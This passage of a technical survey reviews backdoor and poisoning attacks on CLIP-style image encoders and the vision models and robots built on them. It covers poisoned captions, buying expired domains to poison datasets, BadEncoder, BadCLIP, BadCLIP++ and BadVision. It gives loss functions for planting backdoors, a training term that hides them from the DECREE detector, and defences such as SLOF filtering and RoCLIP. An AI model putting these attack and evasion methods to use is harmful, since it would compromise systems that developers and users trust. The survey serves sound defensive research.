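The average similarity between random pairs of unit vectors equals the squared length of their average vector. An average similarity of 0.78 among triggered images therefore means that their average embedding has length $\sqrt{0.78}\approx 0.88$, and that a typical triggered image has a cosine of 0.88 with one shared direction. For ordinary images, whose average similarity is 0.1, the figure is $\sqrt{0.1}\approx 0.32$. So besides adding a hint of the target concept, the patch obscures much of what distinguishes a kitchen from a car park. Software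 that reads only this embedding would receive nearly the same input for very different scenes.

Carlini and Terzis turned this clustering into a measure, the backdoor z-score:

$$z=\frac{\operatorname{mean}\,\langle f(u\oplus b),f(v\oplus b)\rangle-\operatorname{mean}\,\langle f(u),f(v)\rangle}{\sigma}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are random images, $f$ is the image encoder, the angle brackets denote cosine similarity, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the similarity between ordinary images. The published definition divides by the variance, but the paper's text reports results in standard deviations. A similarity of 0.78 is about five standard deviations above normal. The researchers preferred this measure for further tests because it varies less between training runs, and because measuring success rates at three poisoning rates had taken almost 10,000 GPU-hours. The measure shows how tightly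 the triggered images cluster, but not whether the cluster lies near the target label.

### Dataset size, model size and patch placement

In these tests, enlarging the dataset mostly did not dilute the poison. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about as strong in a dataset of 3 million pairs as in one of 50,000, although the poisoning rate was sixty times lower. With 75 poisoned pairs, it stayed strong up to a million pairs but weakened at two and three million. Once there are enough poisoned pairs, their number seems to matter more than their share of the dataset, but the number needed does appear to rise with the size of the dataset. These curves don't show what happens at 400 million pairs.

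Larger models were easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million learned it in only some runs (z-scores ranged from 0.3 to 5.4), and one with 30 million learned it every time. The 30-million-parameter model is still small compared with the 400-million-parameter SigLIP encoder in PaliGemma, but Carlini and Terzis did not have the budget to test larger ones.

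The better placement for the patch depended on the number of poisons. With 75 poisons, a patch that was always in the same corner gave a z-score of 2.5, while patches in random places gave almost nothing, presumably because a moving patch is harder to learn. Above roughly 300 poisons, random placement gave the stronger backdoor, and the patch worked wherever it appeared in a test image. A sticker on a table moves around the camera image as the robot moves, so a backdoor that works only in one corner would be unreliable against a robot.

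### Why later papers report near-perfect success

In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) also used a patch and a ResNet-50 and poisoned 0.01% of CC3M, but their success rate was 100%. They describe their experiments as a successful reproduction of Carlini and Terzis and do not discuss the gap between 50% and 100%. Differences in set-up probably explain it.

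Huang and colleagues wrote their false captions from templates such as "a photo of a banana", the same kind of template the zero-shot classifier uses for its labels. Carlini and Terzis deliberately avoided such templates in their backdoor tests and used only captions from the training data, so their model had to generalise from ordinary sentences to the test labels.

The target class differed too. Huang and colleagues always used "banana", partly because the word is frequent in CC3M. Carlini and Terzis drew target classes at random from ImageNet, many of which are rare in captions. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that over half of the ImageNet classes had too few captions in a set of a million pairs to supply even 30 poisons. Huang and colleagues also used a different optimiser from Carlini and Terzis, and could retrieve only 2.3 million of the CC3M pairs because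 many links no longer worked. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

The 100% success rate from poisoning 0.01% of the data is not a general result for CLIP. With a Vision Transformer as the image encoder, Huang and colleagues report 99.8% success for the patch at 0.1%, ten times the poisoning rate. A clean-label version, with true captions about bananas, poisoned 0.07% of the data and succeeded 95% of the time on the ResNet but 19% on the Vision Transformer. This complicates the finding that bigger models are easier to backdoor, since the Vision Transformer is the larger of the two, but it may have learned less from such a small dataset. Targeted poisoning at 0.01% succeeded on both encoders.

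All these models are weak by current standards. The poisoned ResNet-50 reached 17% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, while Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% with 400 million pairs. The experiments also used CLIP's loss, not SigLIP's.

### Poison in the text

Yao and colleagues focused on the captions. They observed that a caption about the target concept usually also describes a background, and that an unsuitable background weakens the poison. Their method, ToxicTextCLIP, separates the words for the concept from the words for the background and gives priority to captions whose background suits the concept. A text generator then produces more captions of this kind, which helps with rare concepts.

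The targeted attack uses poisoned captions to make the model misclassify specific images. Yao and colleagues chose 24 images, gave each a random wrong ImageNet class and 35 poisoned captions, and trained a CLIP model on a million pairs from CC3M. The attack succeeded on 23 of the 24 images (95.8%), while the older method from *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* succeeded on 15. Leaving out either the selection step or the generator lowered success to 83–88%. Better captions clearly help, though with only 24 images, a difference of one or two means little.

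In the backdoor attacks, the trigger is a word or sentence in the text. The attacker pairs images of boats with captions about other things and adds the trigger to each caption. After training on these pairs, the model should return boats for any search query that contains the trigger. The top result was a boat for 98.7% of queries with a trigger sentence and 92.7% with a single rare word, compared with 0.4% for a clean model. The single-word version used 100 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data. Adding the same triggers to randomly chosen captions gave 64% and 72%, respectively, so much of the weakness lies in CLIP's training and doesn't depend on clever wording. On a million of the noisier Flickr pairs, the new method reached 79% and 71%.

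These captions would not stand out for poor grammar. Their perplexity under a language model was 409, against 755 for the original web captions (lower means more predictable). The defences RoCLIP, CleanCLIP and SafeCLIP each reduced the targeted attack's success rate on CC3M, but it remained at 64% or more.

A text trigger could affect a robot that processes instructions with CLIP's text encoder, as CLIPort does. It couldn't affect OpenVLA this way, because OpenVLA doesn't use SigLIP's text encoder. TidyBot gives the text encoder a short list of category names, so an attacker would have to get the trigger into one of those names. Yao and colleagues tested image search and classification, but not robots.

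### Encoders trained without captions

Encoders trained on images without captions can also be poisoned. Image-only contrastive learning pulls together the embeddings of two random crops of the same image and pushes apart the embeddings of crops from different images. It relies on two parts of one image belonging together, just as CLIP relies on an image belonging with its caption.

*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) used composite images that place the target image next to an image of the wrong class. When training takes one crop from each half, it pulls the two crops' embeddings together. The attacker does not need to know the encoder's architecture, its loss or the rest of the data. With 1% of the data poisoned, a classifier trained on the encoder mislabeled the target as the wrong class in 40 to 100% of trials, depending on the datasets. Each figure comes from ten trials, and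 the highest come from a task with only two classes (mask or no mask), which makes a wrong label more likely. In one test, the average similarity between the target and images of the wrong class rose from 0.18 to 0.69.

CorruptEncoder, from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, is the backdoor version. Each poisoned image contains an object of the target class and, elsewhere, the trigger patch. Zhang and colleagues chose the layout to maximise the probability that one crop shows only the object and the other only the trigger:

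$$p=\frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

Here $s$ is the size of the crops, $S$ is the largest possible size, $p_1(s)$ is the probability that the first crop lies inside the object and misses the trigger, and $p_2(s)$ is the probability that the second crop contains the trigger and misses the object. With 0.5% of the data poisoned and only three example images of the target class, images with the trigger got the target label 72 to 96% of the time across four classification tasks. For PoisonedEncoder, adapted to the same purpose, the rate was 44 to 77%.

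The formula also suggests a defence: if training always takes the two crops from nearby parts of the image, they rarely separate the object from the trigger. This cut the attack's success rate on one task from 90% to 1%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images from about 61% to 56%, a loss that Zhang and colleagues consider too large.

These attacks are relevant to the DINOv2 half of OpenVLA's vision, which false captions cannot affect. DINOv2's training also compares different crops of an image, but neither team tested it. The attacks need much more poisoned data than caption attacks do. If DINOv2 needed the same 0.5%, an attacker would have to poison 710,000 of its 142 million images and get them past its curation. Zhang and colleagues also extended CorruptEncoder to image and caption pairs, where it outperformed Carlini and Terzis's backdoor, especially when the data contained few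 pairs about the target class.

### Getting the pairs into someone's training set

These experiments all start with the poison already in the data. Carlini and colleagues asked whether an outsider could put it there, and the main route they found was through the expired domains described earlier. They tested whether controlling only the images was enough by simulating the attack on a private copy of LAION-400M.

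In one experiment, researchers picked ten target classes and an unrelated image for each. They used that image to replace 1,000 training images whose captions mentioned the class, all hosted on domains that an attacker could have bought for at most $1,000 in total. After training, the model labeled six of the ten images as their target classes. In a second test, nine of ten harmless images triggered the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The filter compares an image's CLIP embedding with those of a list of forbidden concepts.

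Each attack poisoned about 0.00025% of LAION-400M, which is over a hundred times larger than CC3M and similar in size to CLIP's own training set. This is the best evidence that dataset size alone offers little protection, but it is thin. All 20 attacks shared one training run, so the total share of poisoned data was nearer 0.005%, and it is unclear how much the result would vary in another run. The team did not test a backdoor at this scale.

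The attack also needs someone to download the data after the attacker buys the domains. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, returning only error messages. They counted at least 10 downloads a month of LAION-400M and 29 of CC3M. In all, they could have poisoned over 800 downloads. New datasets can be exposed too. On the day COYO-700M came out in August 2022, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000, because collecting the data had taken nearly a year and some domains had lapsed.

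A second attack, which mainly threatens language models, targets Wikipedia, where editors usually undo vandalism quickly. Many training sets use periodic snapshots of the site, and the snapshot process copies articles in a predictable order. An edit made shortly before an article is copied can remain in the snapshot after editors have removed it from the site. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the attack could have affected 6.5% of English articles, though rate limits and bans would lower that figure. Copying articles in random order, or holding back a snapshot until editors have had time to correct it, would make the attack much harder.

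Maintainers of image datasets can counter this attack by publishing a cryptographic hash of every image, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes. Downloaders then discard any image that doesn't match its hash. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC3M, added hashes, and the most widely used download tool added an option to check them. A reviewer of the paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. The team replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection, and that three more had been released without hashes since the team first published its findings.

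The protection can discard usable images, which may explain why it is optional. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals byte for byte. Most of the others had probably been resized or compressed again. A strict check would therefore discard more than half of the usable images, and many people prefer the more accurate model they get by training on all of them. A looser fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep these images, but an attacker can design an image to match it.

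Hashes also do not protect against images that were poisoned before the maintainer first recorded them. An attacker can publish false pairs on their own website and wait for a crawler, without needing an expired domain. This also lets them write the captions, as ToxicTextCLIP requires, but they cannot be sure that a dataset will include their pages. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a pair only if it appears on many independent sites, but they leave open how to do this.

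Some backdoors may arise without an attacker. Huang and colleagues noticed that 798 similar images in CC3M, about 0.03% of the dataset, share one caption about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles. They searched for a pattern that would make a model match other images to this caption, and found one that worked on 92% of test images in their own model and 99% in a public model trained on CC12M, a larger dataset of the same kind. Such searches can sometimes find patterns that fool a model without a backdoor, so the success rates alone don't prove that the repeated caption created one.

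## Backdoors built into a released encoder and inherited by other models

False captions only move the embeddings of triggered images towards the embedding of a word. A checkpoint supplier controls the training, so they can start from a clean public encoder, choose the exact embedding a triggered image should get, and test the result before releasing it.

In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tried to make an encoder give any picture with the trigger nearly the same embedding as one chosen target picture. When they planted a backdoor in a CLIP encoder with Carlini and Terzis's method, the average similarity between triggered pictures and the target rose only from 0.232 to 0.265. With their own training objective, on a larger CLIP encoder, it rose from 0.286 to 0.850.

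Developers who build on such an encoder can end up with a backdoored model even if their data is clean and their labels are correct. Researchers say the new model inherits the backdoor.

### BadEncoder

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, start from a clean image encoder $f$ and train a modified copy $f'$. The attacker picks a trigger $e$, such as a white square in the corner of the image, and a reference image $r$ from the target class, such as a photo of a truck. They also need a set $D$ of ordinary images, which need no labels. With one trigger and one reference image, training minimises

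$$L=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}s\big(f'(x\oplus e),f'(r)\big)-\lambda_1\,s\big(f'(r),f(r)\big)-\frac{\lambda_2}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}s\big(f'(x),f(x)\big)$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. The first term moves triggered images to the truck's embedding. The second keeps the truck's embedding where the clean encoder put it, so that later classifiers still recognise it as a truck. The third keeps the embeddings of ordinary images unchanged, which preserves accuracy and, in CLIP, the match with the unmodified text encoder.

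When a developer trains a classifier on features from $f'$, the classifier learns to label embeddings near the truck photo's embedding as "truck". A ship photo with a white square in the corner has an embedding in the same place, so the classifier labels it a truck too, even though the attacker never tampered with the developer's data or training.

The attack needed all three terms. With the full objective, on a small encoder trained without captions, the new classifier put 99.7% of triggered test images in the target class. Removing the second term lowered this attack success rate to 59%, and removing either the first or the third lowered it to about 9%. Removing the third also cut accuracy on clean images from 76% to 50%.

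The attack's success depends heavily on the reference image. One truck photo gave a success rate of 99.7%, but two others gave 12% and 0.2% because the new classifier didn't recognise them as trucks. Using all three photos together gave 99.2%, so an attacker can use several photos to reduce the risk of relying on a bad one.

Jia and colleagues then attacked OpenAI's CLIP image encoder without access to its training data. They tested the attack on classifying traffic signs, house numbers, and ten classes of everyday objects and animals. It succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images in all three tasks, both with newly trained classifiers and with zero-shot classification. Accuracy on clean images never fell by more than 1.8 percentage points.

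The zero-shot result on house numbers means little, because clean CLIP classified only 12% of the digits correctly and already labeled 54% of the triggered images as the target digit. The object task is better evidence, because clean CLIP was 94.6% accurate and labeled 10% of triggered images as the target class. The backdoor raised that 10% to almost 100%.

### DECREE looks for the cluster

Older backdoor scanners, such as Neural Cleanse, check classifiers. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and flags the classifier if one class needs an unusually small trigger. It missed all three backdoored classifiers that Jia and colleagues tested. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) ran it on three classifiers built on one backdoored encoder. It flagged only the one whose classes included the attacker's target. A zero-shot system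 like TidyBot has no trained classifier to scan.

Feng and colleagues therefore built DECREE, which scans the encoder directly. It relies on the clustering that Carlini and Terzis had measured. In one backdoored encoder, adding the trigger raised the average similarity between random images from 0.24 to 0.99. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29. DECREE searches for the smallest pattern that makes images cluster this tightly:

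$$\min_{m,\,q}\;\lVert m\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{mean}\,\cos\big(f(u'),f(v')\big)>\beta,\qquad u'=(1-m)\,u+m\,q$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are ordinary images, $q$ is the pattern, the mask $m$ sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, and $v'$ is $v$ with the same pattern added. The threshold $\beta$ is the required similarity. A clean encoder has no existing cluster, so only a large pattern can produce that similarity. DECREE divides the size of the pattern it finds by the largest possible size and treats a score below 0.1 as a sign of a backdoor.

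In tests on 444 encoders, including versions of CLIP, DECREE was consistently accurate at detecting backdoors, even with little or none of the pretraining data. It assumes that the attacker uses one fixed trigger that works on images of any class. It also works only if a backdoored encoder responds to small patterns much more strongly than a clean one does, and later attackers tried to remove that difference.

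### BadCLIP fits the trigger to the encoder

BadEncoder uses an arbitrary white square, so training has to change the encoder a lot to connect the square with the target. *BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) first designs a patch that the clean CLIP encoder already places close to the target, here "banana". Training then changes the weights less, which leaves less for a detector to find.

For the backdoor to survive later training, the patch must also move an image's embedding close to those of real banana photos. If the new owner fine-tunes the encoder on clean data, that data will probably include bananas with correct captions, which strengthen the link between that part of the embedding space and the word "banana". Images with the patch are already embedded there, so clean training is unlikely to move them away.

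For each image $x$ and a banana photo $b$, the patch $\delta$ minimises a loss of the form

$$L_t+\lambda_1\max\Big(0,\;d\big(f(x\oplus\delta),f(b)\big)-\lambda_2\,d\big(f(x\oplus\delta),f(x)\big)+\gamma\Big)$$

The text term $L_t$ is low when triggered images match captions about bananas. In the image term, $d$ is the distance between embeddings and $\gamma$ is a margin. This term pulls the triggered image's embedding towards that of the banana photo and away from that of the original image. The encoder $f$ stays fixed during this step. The attacker then fine-tunes CLIP on 500,000 image-caption pairs. In 0.3% of them, the image carries the patch and the caption is about bananas.

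The model backdoored with BadCLIP labelled 98.8% of triggered ImageNet pictures "banana". After Liang and colleagues fine-tuned it with CleanCLIP, a defence designed for CLIP, the rate was still 89.6%. The same treatment cut the rate for a backdoor with an ordinary patch from 96.3% to 17.1%. Optimising the patch against both text and images made the backdoor harder to remove. After CleanCLIP, the rate was 74.5% for patches optimised only against text and 65.2% for patches optimised only against images. Using captioned pictures from a different source for CleanCLIP lowered BadCLIP's rate only slightly further, to 87.2%.

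DECREE flagged the older attacks in this comparison, including BadEncoder, but not BadCLIP. The pattern it reconstructed for BadCLIP was large and spread over the whole image, like the pattern it reconstructs for a clean encoder.

### BadCLIP++ and later training

*BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack with a patch that looks like a QR code, a familiar sight on posters and packaging. The poisoned captions keep their original words but add a phrase about bananas, so they still partly describe the picture. New loss terms pull the embeddings of all triggered images into a tight cluster and move its centre towards the average embedding of banana photos. An attacker who controls training can also penalise changes to the weights that matter most for normal use.

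The paper includes a proof about why clean fine-tuning fails to remove the backdoor. Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the attack works. After one step of clean training of size $\eta$, it changes by at most

$$\Delta L_{\text{bd}}\le-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{bd}},g_{\text{ft}}\rangle+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,\eta^2\,\lVert g_{\text{ft}}\rVert^2$$

where $g_{\text{bd}}$ and $g_{\text{ft}}$ are the gradients of the backdoor's loss and the clean loss, and $\kappa$ limits how sharply the backdoor's loss can curve. Liang and colleagues prove that the product of the gradients is never negative if the triggered images are close enough to the target class. When it is positive and the step is small, clean training actually helps the backdoor. The guarantee is narrower than it may sound. If the product is zero, the second term still allows the backdoor to weaken, and the proof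 covers only small steps that stay near the poisoned weights.

The experiments test longer training. The table gives the 2026 paper's success rates on ImageNet for CLIP with a ResNet-50. In the second column, the team froze the encoder and trained a single new layer on its features. In the last three, they fine-tuned the encoder itself on clean data, either normally, with CleanCLIP, or with a later defence called CleanerCLIP.

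| Attack | Zero-shot, no defence | New layer on frozen encoder | Normal fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 97.0% | 0.2% | 64.5% | 17.1% | 38.8% |
| BadEncoder | 89.0% | 1.4% | 53.2% | 15.2% | 32.7% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 76.0% | 92.5% | 89.6% | 1.6% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 87.4% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 96.3% |

The ordinary patch almost always works in zero-shot use but almost never works when a new layer classifies the encoder's output, although the encoder's weights are identical in both cases. This is probably because the poisoned captions tie the patch to the word "banana", while the new layer learns from the embeddings of banana photos, which may lie in a different place from the embedding of the word. The two BadCLIP attacks also target the photos' embeddings, and they are the only attacks in the table that carry over to the new layer to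 any great extent.

Some of these figures conflict with earlier ones. On the same benchmark, BadCLIP reached 99.1% through a new layer in its original paper and 76.0% in the 2026 paper. BadEncoder reached over 99% in Jia and colleagues' tests but 1.4% in the 2026 paper. The classifier may not have recognised the reference image among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, whereas Jia and colleagues' tasks had between 10 and 43. The 2026 paper doesn't explain either gap. The abstract also reports that BadCLIP++ stays above 99.9% under all 19 defences, which the CleanerCLIP result contradicts.

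DECREE flagged 10% of the BadCLIP++ encoders, 30% of the BadCLIP encoders and 80% of those backdoored with an ordinary patch. It flagged 20% of the BadEncoder models, although it had caught BadEncoder in the original BadCLIP comparison. All the rates are multiples of ten, so they probably come from about ten encoders per attack, which is too few to rank the attacks reliably.

### Ordinary objects as triggers

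A trigger can be something already in the picture, such as water, rather than something the attacker adds. *C² ATTACK* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of this kind called Concept Confusion. A separate program scores how strongly each training photo shows the chosen concept. The attacker gives the highest-scoring photos a false label without changing their pixels, then trains CLIP's image encoder together with a classifier. Afterwards the model might label a duck "boat" because the duck is on water.

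With 1% of the training data relabelled, the attack succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 test photos that strongly showed the trigger concept, for each of ten concepts. On two harder datasets, the rates for the ten most effective concepts ranged from 90% to 96%. The target class in the CIFAR-10 tests was "airplane", which was also one of the trigger concepts. A perfect score for that pair proves little, because a classifier without the backdoor would also label many of those photos "airplane". Concepts such as "oven" and "clock" are a fairer test.

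DECREE did not reliably detect these backdoors, as expected, because it searches for a small pattern of pixels. Fine-tuning on clean data lowered the attack success rate only to between 83% and 94%, depending on the dataset.

Hu and colleagues trained the encoder and the classifier together, so they did not test whether a classifier that someone else builds on the encoder would inherit the backdoor. But the attack did need changes deep in the encoder, and its success rate came close to 100% only when more than six of the encoder's last layers were trained.

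If a backdoor's trigger is an ordinary object, the attacker doesn't need anyone to place a sticker in the robot's room, but also can't control when the backdoor activates. A kitchen robot with a backdoor triggered by ovens would probably fail its first ordinary tests.

### False descriptions from LLaVA and MiniGPT-4

Vision-language models resemble modern robot policies more than classifiers do, because they pass many visual features to a language model. Liu and Zhang used a method they call BadVision to attack the image encoders of two such models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. Both models use frozen encoders. LLaVA-1.5 uses a large CLIP Vision Transformer, while MiniGPT-4 uses EVA, which was trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, so only the LLaVA results concern a CLIP-style encoder.

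The trigger is a noise pattern over the whole picture, too faint for people to notice. As in BadCLIP, the attacker first optimises the trigger on the clean encoder. Training then moves the embeddings of triggered pictures to that of a target picture and keeps the embeddings of clean pictures where they were. A third loss term is meant to defeat detectors like DECREE. During training, the attacker repeatedly searches for other noise patterns that would make the embeddings cluster, and trains the encoder to respond to them as a clean encoder would. DECREE runs nearly the same search, so it detects nothing unusual unless it finds the real trigger.

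The backdoored LLaVA described a bus at a stop as a painting of a woman, possibly the Mona Lisa, in a museum. MiniGPT-4 described a small office as a cat lying on a rug. In larger tests, Liu and Zhang counted an attack as successful if the caption contained the main subject of the target picture. The attack succeeded on 100% of triggered pictures with LLaVA on all five datasets, and on 98 to 99% with MiniGPT-4. The same CLIP encoder also produced a 100% success rate in a larger, 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, with no further work by the attacker.

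Even with an untampered encoder, optimised noise produced the target caption in 10 to 53% of cases on LLaVA and in at most 3% on MiniGPT-4. Any success above these rates comes from the backdoor.

The false picture also affected LLaVA's answers to questions. In one driving scene with a red light, LLaVA with a clean encoder advised slowing down. With the backdoored encoder and the trigger, it described a tree-lined road and advised keeping the same speed. This is one example, and no vehicle was involved. Across eight benchmarks, the trigger caused an average relative error of 77.6%. On two sets of questions about pictures, LLaVA still answered nearly 35% correctly, but many of the questions were yes-or-no. It got 54% of those right, which is close to guessing, and 15% of the open ones. Without the trigger, the backdoored encoder lowered LLaVA's scores by 1.4 points on average.

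DECREE flags an encoder as backdoored when its score is below 0.1. The backdoored CLIP encoder scored 0.220, almost the same as the clean encoder's 0.223, and EVA scored 0.498, so DECREE flagged none of them. When Liu and Zhang left out the term that hides the backdoor from detectors, the CLIP score fell to 0.051, low enough for DECREE to flag it.

BadEncoder, adapted to this setting, worked on MiniGPT-4. On LLaVA, it produced the target caption in only about 2% of cases and ruined the model's normal performance. Liu and Zhang suggest that LLaVA's CLIP encoder is too small to learn BadEncoder's backdoor and keep its normal abilities. Their test also gave BadEncoder's white square the same total strength as the faint noise, so it doesn't show what a more conspicuous square would have done.

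### When a later model inherits the backdoor

Freezing the encoder preserves the tampered weights, but the backdoor carries over only if the new model uses the features that the attacker changed. LLaVA uses the encoder's detailed internal features, and BadVision shifted those precisely enough to control whole descriptions. A backdoor aimed only at a word can disappear when a new layer is trained, as the table shows for the ordinary patch. That fits the earlier inference that caption backdoors threaten TidyBot more than CLIPort, though none of these papers tested either robot.

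The attacker also has to guess something about the later task. BadEncoder works only if the later classifier includes the target class and recognises the reference image. BadVision requires less guessing, because a language model can describe almost any target picture. An attacker who only wants to cause failures needs no target. In a second version of BadVision, the trigger moved each picture's features away from their normal position. LLaVA's scores dropped almost to zero, and DECREE also failed to detect this version, scoring it 0.157.

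Light fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor. Liu and Zhang trained their backdoored CLIP encoder on 30,000 clean pictures and then put it into LLaVA, where the attack still succeeded about 94% of the time. But CleanerCLIP reduced BadCLIP's success rate to 1.6%, which shows that some kinds of training can remove a backdoor that survived others. OpenVLA's fine-tuning is far longer than the training in any of these tests and has a different objective, so these results can't be used to estimate how often an attack would still succeed after it.

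Finally, the trigger has to reach the encoder intact. BadVision's noise covers the entire image at low strength, so a sticker on a table couldn't reproduce it, and the attacker would probably need access to the image file or the camera feed. A printed patch is more practical but works less reliably when captured by a camera. BadCLIP++ succeeded 65% of the time in physical tests, compared with 99.99% for a digitally inserted patch.

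## Finding and removing backdoors in contrastive encoders

A defender can filter the training data, change how the encoder trains, repair a finished encoder, or screen the images it receives. Researchers first developed such defenses for ordinary classifiers, and many of those fail on contrastive encoders.

### Why defences for classifiers fail

*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) compares backdoors in classifiers with backdoors in encoders trained on images alone, and does not test CLIP. The researchers poisoned 1% of the training images. In most tests, they did this by adding a trigger to pictures that already belonged to the target class.

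In a classifier, the trigger is an easy shortcut to the label. The model learns it early, so the loss on poisoned images can drop to almost zero while the loss on ordinary images is still high. The poisoned images also form a separate cluster in feature space from clean images with the same label. A defence called Anti-Backdoor Learning flags the images whose loss falls fastest. When it flagged 1% of the data, it caught 92.8% of the poisons in a classifier's training set but only 2.4% in a contrastive encoder's.

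A contrastive encoder is trained without labels that the trigger could predict. It learns to group a poisoned photo of a truck with other trucks only because the photo shows a truck, and with other poisoned photos because they share the trigger. Since the encoder has to learn both the truck and the trigger from the same images, the loss on poisoned images falls at about the normal pace, and their features mix with those of clean trucks. In one encoder, about 31% of the nearest neighbours of clean target-class images were poisoned, and roughly the same share came from the target class itself.

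The size of the trigger matters for the same reason. As the trigger in a classifier's training images grew, the attack's success rate rose to about 100% and stayed there. With one contrastive method, the attack succeeded 57% of the time with a patch 5 pixels wide, but only 0.1% of the time with a patch 10 pixels wide. The images were only 32 pixels wide, so the larger patch probably overwhelmed the features that tied the picture to its class.

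This entanglement also makes pruning, which deletes neurons that clean images rarely activate, ineffective. Deleting about 240 neurons removed the backdoor from a classifier with an acceptable loss of accuracy, but in the contrastive encoders, pruning weakened the backdoor and lowered normal accuracy together.

Huang and colleagues found that Anti-Backdoor Learning did poorly on CLIP trained with false captions, even though a false caption works much like a false label. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a poisoned pair gets a more suspicious score than a clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. For CLIP with a ResNet-50, the AUC was 28% on the standard patch and between 47% and 64% on nine other attacks. The 28% AUC means that patched pairs tended to have a higher loss than clean pairs, whereas the method relies on poisoned pairs having a lower loss.

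### Filtering by sparse neighbourhoods

Huang and colleagues look for a different sign. They train CLIP on the suspect data, draw random samples of 2,048 pairs, and measure how isolated each image's embedding is within its sample. Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from embedding $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, with $k=16$, and let $N_k(q)$ be the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours. The simplified local outlier factor is

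$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

A score near 1 means the area around $q$ is about as crowded as the areas around its neighbours. If $d_k(q)$ is 0.9 and $d_k$ is 0.6 for every neighbour, the score is 1.5 and $q$ looks suspicious. A refinement called DAO raises each ratio to a power that depends on how many dimensions the data occupy near that neighbour.

Poisoned images stand out because they are rare. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a sample of 2,048 images contains 0.2 poisoned images on average. The trigger moves a poisoned image to a separate region of the embedding space. With usually no other poisoned images nearby, its nearest neighbours are clean images some distance away.

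Li and colleagues found almost the opposite in their encoders, where triggered images formed an unusually dense cluster. But they had poisoned at least 1% of the data and compared all the training images at once, so each poison had hundreds of others nearby. Rarity can't fully explain the result on CLIP, though. When Huang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the pairs, which would put about 100 poisons in a sample, SLOF's AUC was still 99.9%. At 10%, the AUC fell to 63%, and raising $k$ to 256 restored it.

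With a ResNet-50, SLOF's AUC was at least 97% on all ten attacks. With a Vision Transformer, it ranged from 71% to 99%, with the lowest on the clean-label patch. That fits the entanglement result, since a true caption pairs the trigger and the real banana with the same text. The team suggests using a ResNet-50 to find the poisons, then training any encoder on the filtered data.

Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retraining from scratch cut the patch's success rate from 100% to 0%, while zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 17.0% to 16.2%. Accuracy fell so little partly because some of the removed pairs were junk, such as placeholders for images that were no longer available.

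The method's main advantage is that it needs no clean data. Scoring CC3M takes 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, but training the first model and retraining the second take about 100 GPU-hours each. For an encoder the size of OpenAI's CLIP, the method requires a second full training run. A robot builder who downloads finished weights can't use it.

### Breaking up suspect pairs during training

RoCLIP is designed to avoid the second run. In *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) observed that early in training, the similarity of poisoned pairs grows more slowly than that of clean pairs. Clean pictures of deer with deer captions all push the weights in similar directions, while few other pairs in the data reinforce the match between a deer picture and a truck caption.

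RoCLIP keeps a changing pool of captions, about 2% as large as the dataset. In every third epoch, it trains the encoders to match each image with the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own. A clean deer photo is usually matched with another caption about deer. A deer photo poisoned with a caption about trucks is unlikely to be matched with another truck caption, so training stops reinforcing the false link. RoCLIP also alters images and captions at random throughout training, for example by cropping pictures and swapping words.

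On a million pairs from CC3M, RoCLIP cut the success rate of a patch backdoor from 78% to 0%, and that of targeted poisoning from 93.75% (15 of 16 images) to 12.5% (two of 16). The defence needs no clean data, and in a smaller test it added about 6% to the training time. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 9.6% to 6.6%, a loss of almost a third, though Yang and colleagues describe zero-shot performance as similar to CLIP's. Classifiers trained on the encoder's features improved, mostly because of the random alterations.

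Those alterations also provided much of the protection. In a smaller experiment, they reduced the backdoor's success rate from 42.3% to 0.33% without the caption pool. The pool mattered more for targeted poisoning, which had a 12.5% success rate with the alterations alone and zero with the pool added.

SafeCLIP, from the same research group, instead divides the image-caption pairs into a safe set and a risky set. The encoders first learn from images and captions separately for several epochs, then train briefly on the pairs. SafeCLIP uses the result to make the division, and treats the two sets differently for the rest of the training. The method depends on dividing the pairs correctly, but in Huang and colleagues' tests on a ResNet-50, its detector had an AUC of only 46 to 86%.

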